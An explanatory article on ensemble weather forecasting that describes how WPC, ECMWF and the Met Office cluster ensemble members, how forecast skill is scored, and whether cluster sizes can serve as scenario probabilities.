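# Reporting forecast uncertainty from clustered ensemble members

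## What an ensemble forecast is and why its members are grouped

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts of the same thing, run from slightly different starting conditions or with different models. Weather centres have issued them routinely since 1992. Each forecast in the set is called a member, and a modern ensemble has several dozen, more than a forecaster can study one by one before a deadline. Some centres therefore sort the members into clusters, groups whose forecasts resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Each cluster represents a scenario, or one course the weather might take. The forecaster then has to judge how likely each scenario is and tell the public both the forecast and how the members differ. Other kinds of forecast also fall into groups, including expert predictions of progress in artificial intelligence, but meteorologists have had decades of practice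 and learn within days whether they were right.

### Why one run is not enough

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and steps it forward in time with the equations of physics. The estimate is always a little wrong, because measurements contain errors and observations cover the globe unevenly. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error at the start can grow fast enough to spoil the forecast. The model also adds errors, since it works on a grid and can only approximate what happens between the grid points.

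Forecasters knew from the early days of computer forecasting that some runs stay accurate for a long time while others fail within a day. In *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts), Buizza and Richardson (2017) describe the search for a way to tell the two apart in advance. The only workable method was to run the model many times, vary each run within the range of forecasters' uncertainty, and see how far the runs diverge.

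Choosing the variations was hard. In the 1980s ECMWF made small random changes to the starting state, but the runs stayed too alike to be useful. American forecasters combined runs started at different times over the previous two days. This worked reasonably well for forecasts more than about a week ahead, but for shorter forecasts the oldest runs were too out of date. The ensemble that ECMWF launched in December 1992 used the disturbances that grow fastest over a day and a half. These made the runs separate about as quickly as real forecasts depart from the truth.

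Theoretical work suggested that about ten members give a good average. Estimating probabilities takes more members. Going from ten to fifty clearly improves the estimates, according to Buizza and Richardson, and going past fifty helps mainly with rare events. Computing time limits how many members can be run. In WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026), Jacob Carley of the US National Weather Service says that one run of the American global model takes about two and a half hours and that a forecast can use tens of thousands of processors.

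### The vocabulary

Suppose a centre runs ten forecasts of the afternoon temperature in one town. In six of them a cold front passes before noon and the temperature is 2°C. In the other four the front stalls to the west and the temperature is 12°C.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Member | One forecast in the ensemble | A single run that gives 12°C |
| Ensemble mean | The average of all members | 6°C |
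| Spread | The standard deviation of the members around the ensemble mean | 4.9°C |
| Lead time | How far ahead the forecast looks | Seven days, if the centre runs it on Monday for the following Monday |
| Multimodal | Having two or more separate peaks | One peak at 2°C and another at 12°C |
| Reliability | Outcomes given a probability of p occur in a fraction p of cases | Of all the days given a 60% chance of a cold afternoon, 60% turn out cold |
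| Underdispersed | Having members that agree more than their accuracy justifies | Week after week the ten members lie within a degree of each other, and their mean misses by four |

Reliability is a property of a long record of forecasts, so a single forecast can neither show nor refute it. Buizza and Richardson state that if an ensemble is reliable, its average spread equals the average error of the ensemble mean. Ferranti and Corti (2011), in *New clustering products*, compared the two for ECMWF's ensemble and found them about equal over autumn 2010. A good ensemble also has as little spread as it can while staying reliable, because reliability alone doesn't make a forecast informative. For example, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly reliable but tells people nothing about that particular day.

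Underdispersion is the more common complaint, and forecasters can sometimes spot it on the day. *Understanding the WPC Cluster Analysis Tools* (Rutz, Staudenmaier and colleagues, 2024) warns about cases where 90 to 100% of one centre's members fall in a single cluster while the other clusters look quite different. The real weather then often falls outside that centre's narrow range. *2026 Ensemble Clustering and Sensitivity Analysis (ECSA) Testbed Final Report* (Coleman, 2026) describes a similar case from a test in spring 2026. The European members for a February snowstorm near Boston covered only a small part of the range of possible outcomes, and one group of forecasters trusted them less for that reason. US forecasters pool ensembles from several centres partly because no centre's ensemble has enough spread by itself.

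### What the mean and the spaghetti plot hide

Forecasters short of time have traditionally looked at one of two summaries. The first is the ensemble mean with a map of the spread. In the example, the mean is 6°C and the spread is 4.9°C, but none of the ten members predicts 6°C. The spread shows that the forecast is uncertain but not how the members are distributed. Ten members spaced evenly from −1.7°C to 13.7°C would have the same mean and spread without forming separate groups.

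Averaging the members cancels unpredictable details, and over many cases individual members do not beat the mean. But the mean can be a poor guide on particular days. *The Use of Ensemble Clustering on a Multimodel Ensemble for Medium-Range Forecasting* (Lamberson, Bodner and colleagues, 2023) describes one such day, 15 February 2021, when a sharp front lay across Tennessee. Afternoon temperatures stayed below −7.5°C in the west of the state and rose above 15°C in the east.

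Their maps show the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up. Dips in that surface (troughs) go with cold and storms, and bulges (ridges) with warmth. The seven-day forecast averaged over 100 members showed a weak trough over the northeastern United States, where a ridge actually formed, and a weak ridge over the centre of the country, where a trough formed. The table gives the anomaly correlation for the eastern region, which measures how well the forecast pattern of departures from normal matches the observed one. A perfect match scores 1, an unrelated pattern 0 and a reversed pattern −1.

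| Seven-day forecast | Members | Anomaly correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all members | 100 | 0.11 |
| Cluster 1 | 39 | −0.07 |
| Cluster 2 | 32 | −0.33 |
| Cluster 3 | 23 | 0.82 |
| Cluster 4 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Canadian mean | 20 | −0.34 |
| American mean | 30 | 0.61 |
| European mean | 50 | 0.02 |

Twenty-nine members had the pattern broadly right, but the other 71 outweighed them in the average. The spread map was darkest over eastern Canada and the northeast, so a forecaster would have known where the forecast was most uncertain, but not what the alternatives were. This is one case, and it comes from the paper that introduces the clustering tool. Comparing the three centres' means would also have shown that the American one differed from the other two. Lamberson and colleagues answer that the centres' means were closer to the overall mean than the cluster means were, and so understated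 the range. They also stress that nobody could have picked cluster 3 in advance.

The second traditional summary is the "spaghetti" plot, which draws one contour line from every member on the same map instead of averaging them. With 100 lines, however, readers can see the rough range and little more, and Lamberson and colleagues found no useful pattern in the plot for the February case. A single contour also leaves out everything else in the forecast, and it is hard to match a group of lines in one region with the corresponding group in another.

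### Two scores

To say that one summary is better than another, forecasters need a way to mark a probability against what happened. For yes-or-no events they use the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For N forecasts, with pᵢ the probability given to the event and oᵢ equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not,

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of snow on each of ten days, and it snows on eight of them. Each snowy day scores 0.04 and each dry day 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Forecasting 100% every day would have averaged 0.20, as would forecasting 60%. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the score, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

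Quantities such as temperature or snow depth need the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It compares the whole forecast distribution with the one value that occurred. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be x or less, and y is the observed value,

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for "x or less", added up over every possible threshold x. For an ensemble of M equally weighted members x₁ to x_M the integral reduces to

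CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the average distance of the members from the truth. The second reduces the score based on how far the members are from one another, so that spread reflecting real uncertainty does not count as error. Again, lower is better, and the score has the same units as the forecast. For a single forecast with no spread, the CRPS is the absolute error.

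The ten-member example shows what the score rewards:

| Observed temperature | CRPS of the ten members | CRPS of the mean alone (6°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 12°C | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 6°C | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The mean scores better than the full ensemble only if the temperature falls in the gap where there were no member forecasts. If the six-to-four split is right, the full ensemble scores 2.4 on average and the mean scores 4.8 (lower is better).

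### What grouping gains and loses

The main reason to cluster ensemble members is to save forecasters time. The Weather Prediction Center (WPC) is the part of the National Weather Service that prepares national forecasts several days ahead. Its *About the QPF Cluster Prototype Page* gives the aim of clustering as fuller information about uncertainty without data overload. The forecaster looks at a handful of scenarios instead of one average or a hundred maps. ECMWF's *Clustering*, a page of its user guide, offers two ways to show a scenario, the average of the cluster or its most central member. It describes clustering as a compromise, because condensing the ensemble can lose important information.

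Ferranti and Corti measured the loss from clustering with the CRPS, for forecasts five to seven days ahead between January and November 2010. They replaced every member with the most central member of its cluster, which reduced 51 different forecasts to at most six, each weighted by the size of its cluster. The full ensemble scored best. The clustered version came second and did significantly better than the same number of members picked at random. The ensemble mean did no better than six random members. The clusters therefore keep much of the ensemble's information, but not all of it.

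Clusters can also mislead. An ensemble's members may scatter evenly with no natural groups, and Ferranti and Corti caution that the number of clusters is not a measure of spread. In the second half of October 2010, ECMWF's method produced between two and five scenarios a day, yet all but two of those scenarios belonged to the same large-scale pattern, and the weather was unusually predictable. The main WPC tool always draws four clusters, even when the members largely agree. Rutz and colleagues describe that case as "slicing the onion really thin", and they tell forecasters to check how much uncertainty there is before opening the clusters. Clusters based on one variable may also miss disagreement in another. WPC found that groups based on pressure heights summarised temperature well but precipitation less well, and built a separate tool for rain and snow.

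### From the first experiments to today's hundred members

Grouping ensemble members is about as old as operational ensemble forecasting. Lamberson and colleagues trace it to a 1990 study by Tim Palmer and co-workers, who grouped ECMWF forecasts for 10 to 30 days ahead and found that one cluster was usually more accurate than the ensemble mean. This is a modest claim, because that cluster could be identified only afterward. When ECMWF began regular ensemble forecasts in December 1992, with 33 members three days a week, clusters were among the first products, and users received them by fax.

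As forecasts improved, the spread among ensemble members shrank, and by the late 2000s the old clustering method only occasionally found more than one cluster. ECMWF's member states still wanted the clustering product, so ECMWF introduced a new method in November 2010. It groups members by how their weather develops over several days and matches each scenario to one of four recurrent patterns over the Atlantic and Europe.

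WPC had tried its own method, but over eight months, forecasts from its two largest clusters did not outperform the European ensemble mean. Development of the present tool began in 2017 as part of an experiment in longer-range forecasting, and its use has since spread through the National Weather Service. Lamberson counted 90 members in an early presentation, but the published version has 100: 50 European, 30 American and 20 Canadian.

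The Weather Prediction Center's *ECSA Testbed Operations Plan 2026* (2026) still listed the same three contributions, with the same numbers, in spring 2026. The center's *Day 3-9 Cluster Prototype Page* was still offering new clusters in October 2026 but did not give a member count. In DESI, a viewer that many forecasters use, half of the European members come from the run 12 hours earlier, so its clusters can differ slightly from the center's. The total may grow, because in December 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather service's parent agency, introduced an ensemble of 31 runs made by an AI model, which it combines with 31 from its physical model. The spring 2026 plan does not include the AI runs among the hundred.

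Five steps lead from these hundred runs to a decision about whether to salt a road. First, software groups the members. Second, forecasters give each group a weight, which may not match its size. Third, they blend the groups into one forecast and work out how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the groups. Fourth, they write up the result, and fifth, people read it. Every later step depends on the groups made in the first, and those groups depend on choices that forecasters rarely see.

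## How members are sorted into clusters

To sort ensemble members into clusters, software needs a measure of how similar two members are. A WPC map of the eastern United States contains heights at almost 5,000 grid points. Heights at neighbouring points tend to rise and fall together, so most of the values are redundant. WPC's software therefore reduces each map to two numbers and clusters the members by those numbers. The European centre and the UK's Met Office measure similarity differently, and the choice of measure affects which scenarios forecasters see.

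### The WPC method

The first step is to choose a variable and a region, which Lamberson and colleagues consider the most important part of the method. The developers chose the height of the 500 hPa surface, averaged over 24 hours, because it usually governs where storms travel and where unusual warmth or cold occurs. The tool covers four regions: the contiguous United States with its surroundings, and three smaller, overlapping regions for the east, centre and west. The software repeats the steps below for each region and forecast day.

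Next, the software finds the patterns that explain most of the differences among the members. Meteorologists call these patterns empirical orthogonal functions, or EOFs, and statisticians know the technique as principal component analysis. Climate scientists normally use it to study how weather varies over time, but WPC applies it to the members of a single forecast. Let xᵢ be the list of heights in member i, x̄ the ensemble mean, dᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ the difference between them, and M the number of members. The covariance matrix

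C = (1/(M − 1)) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

records how the differences at each pair of grid points vary together. The EOFs are its eigenvectors, the patterns eₙ for which

Ceₙ = λₙeₙ

The pattern with the largest λ explains the most variance, and its share is that λ divided by the sum of them all. The second pattern explains as much as possible of what remains. To see how strongly a pattern appears in a member, the software multiplies the member's differences by the pattern, point by point, and adds up the results:

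pᵢₙ = dᵢ · eₙ

This number is the member's principal component. A member with a large positive value looks like the ensemble mean plus the pattern, and one with a large negative value looks like the mean minus the pattern. WPC keeps the first two components and rescales each to a standard deviation of 1. Each member is then a point on a two-dimensional chart centred on the ensemble mean.

The patterns usually have a simple meaning. According to Rutz and colleagues, a single blob over a trough or ridge means the members disagree about its strength. Two blobs of opposite sign, one on each side, mean they disagree about its position or timing. The sign of a pattern is arbitrary until someone compares it with the members.

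The first two patterns sometimes explain little of the variance among ensemble members. In *Comparison of Clustering Approaches in a Multimodel Ensemble for U.S. East Coast*, Kiel and Colle (2024) report that across 180 winter storms the first pattern typically explained 12 to 66% of the variance and the second 6 to 42%. They add that using more patterns changed the results little, because a low percentage often means the members' differences are mostly noise.

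Before grouping the members, the software drops any that lie more than 3.5 standard deviations out on either coordinate. On most days there are none. It then runs k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k clusters so as to make the total squared distance between the points and their cluster averages as small as possible:

J = Σ_c Σ_{i in c} |pᵢ − μ_c|²

Here pᵢ is the position of member i on the chart and μ_c is the average position of the members in cluster c. The algorithm starts with k trial centres. It assigns each member to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until no member changes cluster. WPC's software usually needs fewer than 15 rounds.

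Suppose six members have one coordinate each: −1.2, −1.0, −0.8, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. The table shows how k-means finds two clusters even when both trial centres start on the left.

| Round | Centres | Left cluster | Right cluster | J after the centres move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 and −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.0, −0.8, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 4.67 |
| 2 | −1.2 and 0.24 | −1.2, −1.0, −0.8 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.40 |
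| 3 | −1.0 and 1.0 | No change | No change | 0.40 |

Neither step can raise J, so the algorithm always settles, but with more points it may settle on a sorting that isn't the best. Kiel and Colle ran it ten times and kept the result with the lowest J.

WPC sets the number of clusters, k, to four. Zheng and co-workers found in 2017 that three to five clusters were usually best for East Coast winter storms, and Lamberson and colleagues chose the middle of that range for simplicity. The software numbers the clusters from largest to smallest. For seven-day forecasts in the winter of 2020–21, the median sizes were 34, 27, 22 and 16 members.

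### The forecast for 15 February 2021

On 8 February 2021 the software sorted the hundred members' forecasts for the day of the sharp front over Tennessee. In the eastern region the first EOF, a single blob over the northeastern United States, explained 50.6% of the variance. Members with a positive first coordinate had a stronger ridge there. The second EOF explained 27.3%. Members with a positive second coordinate had a deeper trough over the Upper Midwest and Ontario and a stronger ridge over Atlantic Canada. The remaining 22.1% of the variance had no effect on the grouping.

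| Cluster | Members | Place on the chart | Forecast, compared with the overall mean | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | Lower right | Ridge over the central and eastern US, trough over Atlantic Canada | −0.07 |
| 2 | 32 | Left | Deeper trough over the eastern US | −0.33 |
| 3 | 23 | Upper right | Trough over the central US, ridge over the eastern US and eastern Canada | 0.82 |
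| 4 | 6 | Top | Strongest trough over the central and eastern US, strongest ridge over Atlantic Canada | 0.63 |

Cluster 2 had a trough over the eastern United States where clusters 1 and 3 had a ridge. Averaging them left only a weak trough in the overall mean, which had a correlation of 0.11. When Lamberson and colleagues later plotted the observed weather on the same chart, it was far from the centre, at the outer edge of cluster 3.

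The clusters also differed usefully in temperature, although the software had grouped the members by height alone. Clusters 3 and 4 were warmer than the overall mean ahead of the front and colder behind it, which matched the actual weather. Cluster 3 put the front slightly too far west and cluster 4 slightly too far east. Cluster 3 also had the best precipitation forecast. The five-day forecast, issued two days later, had clusters of 31, 26, 23 and 20 members. The cluster of 23 had the pattern right, and the cluster of 20 came close but did not extend the ridge far enough east. The number of members forecasting something like the real outcome had therefore risen from 29 to 43.

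Members from the same centre share a model but may still forecast different weather. Forecasters often treat the averages of the three centres as if they were clusters, but when a centre's members lie on different sides of the chart, averaging them moves the result back toward the middle. Even so, the averages were not all bad that day, since the American one had a correlation of 0.61.

This problem is general because of how k-means works. However the members are sorted, their total squared distance from the overall mean is the same. It is the sum of the squared distances within groups and the squared distances of the group averages from the overall mean, weighted by group size. K-means minimises the within-group part, which maximises the other. By this measure, sorting by centre can therefore never spread the averages more widely on the chart than the best sorting into four clusters.

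Wider coverage is useful only if the weather sometimes falls in the extra range. Lamberson and colleagues checked 366 forecasts at each lead time from October 2020 to April 2021. For heights and temperatures, the best cluster beat both the best centre average and the best single run at every lead time from three to seven days. The gap was small at three days and larger by six and seven. But they picked the best cluster after the event, and they compared four clusters with only three centres. They acknowledge that adding clusters makes a win more likely.

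### How ECMWF decides whether there are clusters

ECMWF's software sorts 51 ensemble members by their forecasts over Europe and the nearby Atlantic. Ferranti and Corti describe four time windows, which begin 3, 5, 8 and 11 days ahead. Within each window, the software treats each member's successive maps as one long map and finds EOFs that span both time and space. Two members must therefore develop alike over several days to join the same cluster. The software keeps enough EOFs to explain at least 80% of the variance, whereas WPC always keeps two.

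It then tries every number of clusters from two to six. For each number it runs k-means from many random starts and keeps the sorting with the highest ratio

r = variance between the cluster averages / average variance within clusters

where larger clusters count for more in the top line. A high r doesn't prove that the groups are real, because k-means will divide any set of points. The software therefore creates a large number of artificial ensembles. Each has 51 members and the same mean and variance as the real one, but its members come from a distribution with a single peak. It sorts these in the same way and counts how many have a lower r than the real ensemble. That percentage is the significance of the sorting.

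If the significance is below 55% for every number of clusters from two to six, ECMWF reports no clusters. Otherwise, the software chooses the number with the highest significance. If more than one number has a significance above 95%, it chooses the smallest of those instead. For example, if the significance is 50% for two clusters, 70% for three, 96% for four, 98% for five and 90% for six, the software reports four clusters.

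Two further rules limit the number of clusters. The software discards any sorting whose clusters have, on average, less than half the ensemble's usual variance for the season. If it would otherwise choose six clusters with a significance of at least 93%, it looks for a smaller number that reaches 90%.

The 55% threshold is lenient. An ensemble with no real groups would pass it about 45% of the time for any one number of clusters, and the software tries five different numbers. If the five tests were independent, at least one would pass about 95% of the time. They aren't, so the true rate is probably between 45% and 95%, before the extra rules remove some cases. ECMWF's software can therefore report that there are no clusters, but any clusters it does report are not strong evidence of separate peaks.

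In Ferranti and Corti's example, the forecast of 2 February 2011 produced clusters of 22, 15 and 14 members for the window five to seven days ahead. At the start of the window, all three scenarios had the same large-scale pattern. By the end, the first had strengthening westerly winds across the Atlantic, the second had weak westerlies and a deep low near the Azores, and the third had high pressure spreading over the United Kingdom. Clustering only the first day of the window might have missed this split. According to ECMWF's user guide, such scenarios are now limited to the first ten days, and longer forecasts use fixed, recurrent weather patterns instead.

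### Fuzzy clusters and displaced rain

Ordinary k-means puts each member wholly in one cluster, even if it lies almost halfway between two. Fuzzy k-means gives each member a degree of membership in every cluster, and the degrees add up to 1. In the usual version, membership falls with the square of the distance to the cluster's centre. A member twice as far from one centre as from another, with no other centres nearby, belongs 20% to the farther cluster and 80% to the nearer. Forecasters can use the degrees to leave out borderline members, as Harr and co-workers did for Pacific typhoons in 2008. Zheng and co-workers instead placed each member in the cluster where its degree was highest, which Lamberson and colleagues say probably gives the same result as ordinary k-means. WPC's developers call their method a variation of fuzzy clustering, but they use the ordinary algorithm because they didn't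 want to leave out large numbers of members. Fuzzy k-means can also be slower, and in one of Kiel and Colle's cases it took 82 iterations to converge, compared with 8 for ordinary k-means.

The Met Office has built an experimental tool for rain, where comparing maps point by point works badly. If two members predict the same band of rain 50 kilometres apart, such a comparison counts two errors, one where the first member has rain alone and one where the second does. *Assessing the Value of Clustering Convection-Permitting Ensemble Forecasts* (Gainford, Frame and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure based on displacement. The software marks the wettest tenth of each map, so that only the location of the rain counts and not the amount. It then blurs two maps over wider and wider circles until they are sufficiently alike. The distance between them is

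D = 0.808 × Q × r

where r is the radius of the circle at that point and Q is the fraction of the rain areas that did not overlap to begin with. The software averages these distances over 12 hours and runs k-medoids, an algorithm that represents each cluster by one of its own members, the medoid. K-medoids chooses the medoids that give the smallest total distance from each member to its nearest medoid. With 18 members and four clusters there are only 3,060 possible sets of medoids, so the software tries them all and doesn't depend on a lucky start. A medoid is also a forecast that the model really produced, whereas an average can blur several storms into one that no member predicted.

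This tool would work alongside an older one, Decider. *Operational and prototype ensemble clustering post-processing approaches at the Met Office* (Neal, Titley and colleagues, 2024) describes how Decider assigns each member to one of 30 weather patterns that the Met Office defined in advance. Forecasters can learn these patterns and their usual effects, but a fixed list can't adapt to how the members differ on a particular day.

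### Where the sorting goes wrong

Forecasters can't tell from WPC's chart when the four clusters divide members that largely agree. The software rescales both coordinates, so the points look equally scattered whether the members differ by ten metres or two hundred. Forecasters have to look at the EOF maps, which are in metres, to see how large the differences are. J can't be used to decide when to stop dividing either, because it can fall even when the choice of split is arbitrary. In the six-member example, a third cluster would split the group on the right and cut J from 0.40 to 0.16, whether the member at 0.6 or the one at 1.4 became the new cluster.

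Gainford and colleagues saw the same effect in real forecasts when they compared the Met Office's global ensemble with its more detailed UK ensemble over the summer of 2023. At the shortest lead times, almost 60% of the UK ensemble's sortings into three clusters included a cluster with only one member, against 38% for the global ensemble. Gainford and colleagues think the usual cause is using too many clusters when members still lie close together, as they do this early in a forecast. The algorithm then keeps the natural groups and splits off the member farthest from its medoid. A lone member can also represent a truly different forecast.

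Some WPC users want the number of clusters to vary. A newer WPC page for rainfall does this, as Coleman, Nelson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Diving into the Forecast with Ensemble Clustering and Sensitivity Analysis*. It uses the silhouette score, which for each member is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The software picks the number of clusters with the best score. However, the score needs at least two clusters, so it can't by itself show that there is only one.

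ECMWF's number of clusters also varies, but it does not measure spread because the significance test depends on the ratio r. If every member's difference from the mean doubled, the variance between clusters and the variance within them would both quadruple, and r would stay the same. The test would find the same groups at the same significance, although the forecast had become far less certain. Only the rule about seasonal variance takes the size of the differences into account. Since ECMWF sorts each time window separately, a forecast can also have more clusters at three days than at ten.

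Clustering over a large region can hide differences that matter locally. In a Detroit forecast described by Rutz and colleagues, when the software used the whole contiguous United States, the height over the city was about 5,520 metres in all four clusters, and a forecaster might have concluded that the members agreed. But the clusters reflected disagreements about a trough over the northern Great Plains and ridges over eastern North America and the Gulf of Alaska, and even weather over the central Atlantic had some influence. When the software used only the central region, the same members formed clusters that ranged from about 5,440 to 5,560 metres over Detroit, which was still less than the members' full spread.

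In the Met Office study, the benefit of using a detailed ensemble also depended on the region. Over the whole United Kingdom, its clusters had no clear advantage over those from the global ensemble. In a smaller area with dangerous thunderstorms, the detailed ensemble's clusters separated distinct rainfall scenarios and gave better probabilities.

The choice of clustering variable causes similar problems. Lamberson and colleagues found that the best height cluster had slightly smaller rainfall errors than the best centre average, but the difference was not always statistically significant. For winter storms on the East Coast, Kiel and Colle compared 12-hour precipitation results from members grouped by sea-level pressure with results from members grouped by precipitation itself. The pressure groups did worse, especially when several members had little precipitation. Rutz and colleagues warn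 that small features on a cluster's rainfall map may be coincidental, because the height pattern did not necessarily cause them. ECMWF's developers advise anyone mainly interested in surface weather to make new clusters from surface variables.

Kiel and Colle also described each storm by its lowest pressure and the north-south and east-west distances of that point from its position in the ensemble mean. Grouping on these three numbers gave smaller errors in the storm's position and strength than grouping on EOFs. It worked less well when the region contained two storms, because the lowest pressure could jump from one to the other. The choice of algorithm mattered less. Different algorithms produce clusters that only partly match, but most of the 18 combinations that Kiel and Colle tested improved on the overall mean by similar amounts.

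Forecasters often complain that WPC's clusters lack continuity from one day to the next. WPC's software sorts the members separately for each forecast day, so cluster 2 on Tuesday may have few members in common with cluster 2 on Wednesday. A forecaster following a three-day storm therefore can't track one cluster across the three daily maps. Using one day's groups for the other days would restore continuity, but Kiel and Colle found that this gave less accurate scenarios than sorting each day separately. ECMWF accepts some of that loss of accuracy by keeping membership constant within each window.

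In December 2024, Coleman and colleagues planned to add a consistency method to the DESI viewer, similar to one the Japan Meteorological Agency uses, if tests went well. They were also exploring clusters that could merge or branch as the members drew together or apart.

### Learned and user-specific clusters

EOFs build every map by adding and subtracting fixed patterns, which suits smooth fields such as pressure but not patchy ones such as rain. Météo-France has experimented with autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress a map into a short list of numbers and rebuild the map from it. In *Rainfall Classification of Kilometer-Scale Ensemble Forecasts Using Convolutional Neural Networks and SOMs*, Mounier, Raynaud and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on four years of hourly rainfall forecasts. The autoencoders did better than principal component analysis in measured scores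 and subjective judgement. A second network, called a self-organising map, sorted the compressed forecasts into classes. Forecasters helped merge similar classes, leaving 22. These serve as a fixed reference for sorting the members of new forecasts.

Compression can also erase the differences between members that clustering needs. *Learning low-dimensional representations of ensemble forecast fields using autoencoder-based methods* (2025) reports that these differences are often weaker than the differences between places on the map. In early experiments, a network that compressed all the members together learned the differences between places and rebuilt little more than the ensemble mean. The solution was to compress each member separately and then fit a bell-shaped distribution to the results. This restores the spread, but the distribution has only one peak. New forecasts drawn from it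 would not reproduce separate clusters, so the individual compressed members are the useful output for clustering.

Other work at Météo-France clusters members according to what a particular user needs to know. For example, a wind farm's output doesn't rise steadily with the wind. A turbine already running at full power gains nothing from a stronger wind, but a similar change at lower speeds can greatly alter its output. Two forecasts can therefore look different on a wind map but imply the same output for a power company.

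*Ensemble weather forecasting scenarios tailored to users' needs* (Roubelat, Joly and colleagues, 2024) adds to the autoencoder a network that predicts wind energy production from the compressed map. Training penalises errors in both rebuilding the wind map and predicting production. Forecasts with similar production tend to end up close together, and the software sorts them by this closeness. The training data covered five years of wind energy production and winds 100 metres above the ground in northwestern France.

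*Ensemble Weather Forecasting Scenarios Tailored to Users' Needs* (Roubelat, Mounier and colleagues, 2026), the developers' fuller account, reports that these scenarios represented the link between wind and production better than scenarios based on wind alone. It illustrates the method with one sudden change in wind power. Martinet, Güell and colleagues describe using a similar classification to give the energy sector a main scenario for electricity production and secondary ones. The developers say the design can be adapted to other users by replacing the production figures with another measure of impact, and each user would then receive different clusters from the same members.

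## Whether a cluster's share of members is its probability

After sorting the members, forecasters need a probability for each scenario, and the usual way to get one is to count. A cluster's share is the fraction of all members that fall in it:

s_c = n_c / M

A cluster's share of members is s_c = n_c/M, where n_c is the number of members in cluster c and M is the number in the whole ensemble. The cluster's weight, w_c, is the probability the forecaster assigns to it. The default rule is w_c = s_c. For ECMWF's forecast of 2 February 2011, which had clusters of 22, 15 and 14 members, the rule gives 43%, 29% and 27%. Ferranti and Corti, however, write only that the counts give "an indication" of the probabilities, and they treat the two smaller clusters as equally likely.

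The rule explicitly assumes that all members are equally likely. This means the real weather should behave like a 52nd member drawn from the same distribution as the other 51. If it does, a cluster with 43% of the members will be closest to the real weather about 43% of the time.

The closest scenario can still be far from correct. When Kiel and Colle clustered forecasts of East Coast winter storms on two EOFs, the closest of five scenarios misplaced the storm's centre by an average of 879 kilometres at seven to nine days ahead.

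### When members are not equally likely

WPC's hundred members include 50 European, 30 American and 20 Canadian runs because, as Lamberson and colleagues explain, those are the forecasts its staff have available. The numbers weren't chosen to reflect differences in accuracy, so counting every member equally gives the European model half the total weight regardless of its record. More than half may even be justified, since Zheng and co-workers found in 2019, according to Kiel and Colle, that European members were more likely than American or Canadian ones to be in the cluster closest to the real weather.

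A forecaster can separate the two issues by giving each centre its own weight:

w_c = Σ_m v_m × (n_mc / n_m)

Here v_m is the weight of centre m, n_m is its number of members and n_mc is the number of those members in cluster c. The centre weights add up to 1. Counting members is the special case where each centre's weight is its fraction of the ensemble. Suppose a cluster of 63 members contains all 50 European members, 8 of the 30 American ones and 5 of the 20 Canadian ones.

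| Weights for the European, American and Canadian centres | Weight of the cluster |
|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (count the members) | 63% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% (treat the centres equally) | 51% |
| 0%, 60%, 40% (leave out the European members) | 26% |

In WPC's spring 2026 test, the forecasters who distrusted the European members for the February snowstorm near Boston faced a similar problem. Coleman reports that the largest cluster in their six-day precipitation forecast was mostly European and had 63% of the members, but they gave it less weight than that in their public message. He advises checking whether one centre dominates a cluster, because a cluster with members from all three centres deserves more confidence.

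Underdispersion distorts shares even when all the members come from one model. Suppose the members' forecasts of a storm's position follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 kilometres, but the storm's actual position varies around the ensemble mean with a standard deviation of 150. K-means with three clusters would put about 46% of the members in the middle cluster and 27% in each outer one. The storm would be closest to the middle cluster's mean 32% of the time and to each outer cluster's mean 34% of the time, so the largest cluster would be slightly less likely than either of the others.

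In the worst case, the actual weather falls outside all the clusters. Coleman notes that for the February storm, even the forecasts made on 20 February, three days ahead, underestimated the snowfall across the ensemble's range. LaGuardia airport in New York reported 22.5 inches. Reweighting the existing scenarios could not have corrected the underestimate.

A cluster's share also depends on the clustering algorithm. The largest of five clusters held an average of 31% of the members across Kiel and Colle's storms with k-means, and 58% with an algorithm that tends to put outliers in clusters of their own. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a broader scenario should have a higher probability, but a percentage means little to readers who don't know how much the scenario covers.

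### Testing shares against the weather

Kiel and Colle tested the rule on 180 winter storms from 2007 to 2015, using 90 members (50 European, 20 American and 20 Canadian) and forecasts from one to nine days ahead. They could use 59% to 70% of the storms, depending on the variable and lead time, because the archive had gaps and they had to exclude some storms. They applied six algorithms to three sets of coordinates, making 18 methods, and nearly always obtained five clusters.

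For each forecast, they ranked the clusters by size and found the one whose average was closest to the observed weather. They then counted how often each rank was closest. They adjusted these counts for the average size of the clusters at each rank, because larger clusters should be closest more often. After the adjustment, a rank scores 20% if it is closest exactly as often as its average cluster size implies.

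| Variable | 1–3 days ahead | 4–6 days ahead | 7–9 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure | Smallest cluster closest too rarely in at least 7 methods | Sizes roughly right | Largest cluster closest too rarely in 13 methods |
| 12-hour precipitation | Smallest cluster closest too rarely in at least 5 methods | Largest cluster closest too rarely in 10 methods | Largest cluster closest too rarely in all 18 methods |

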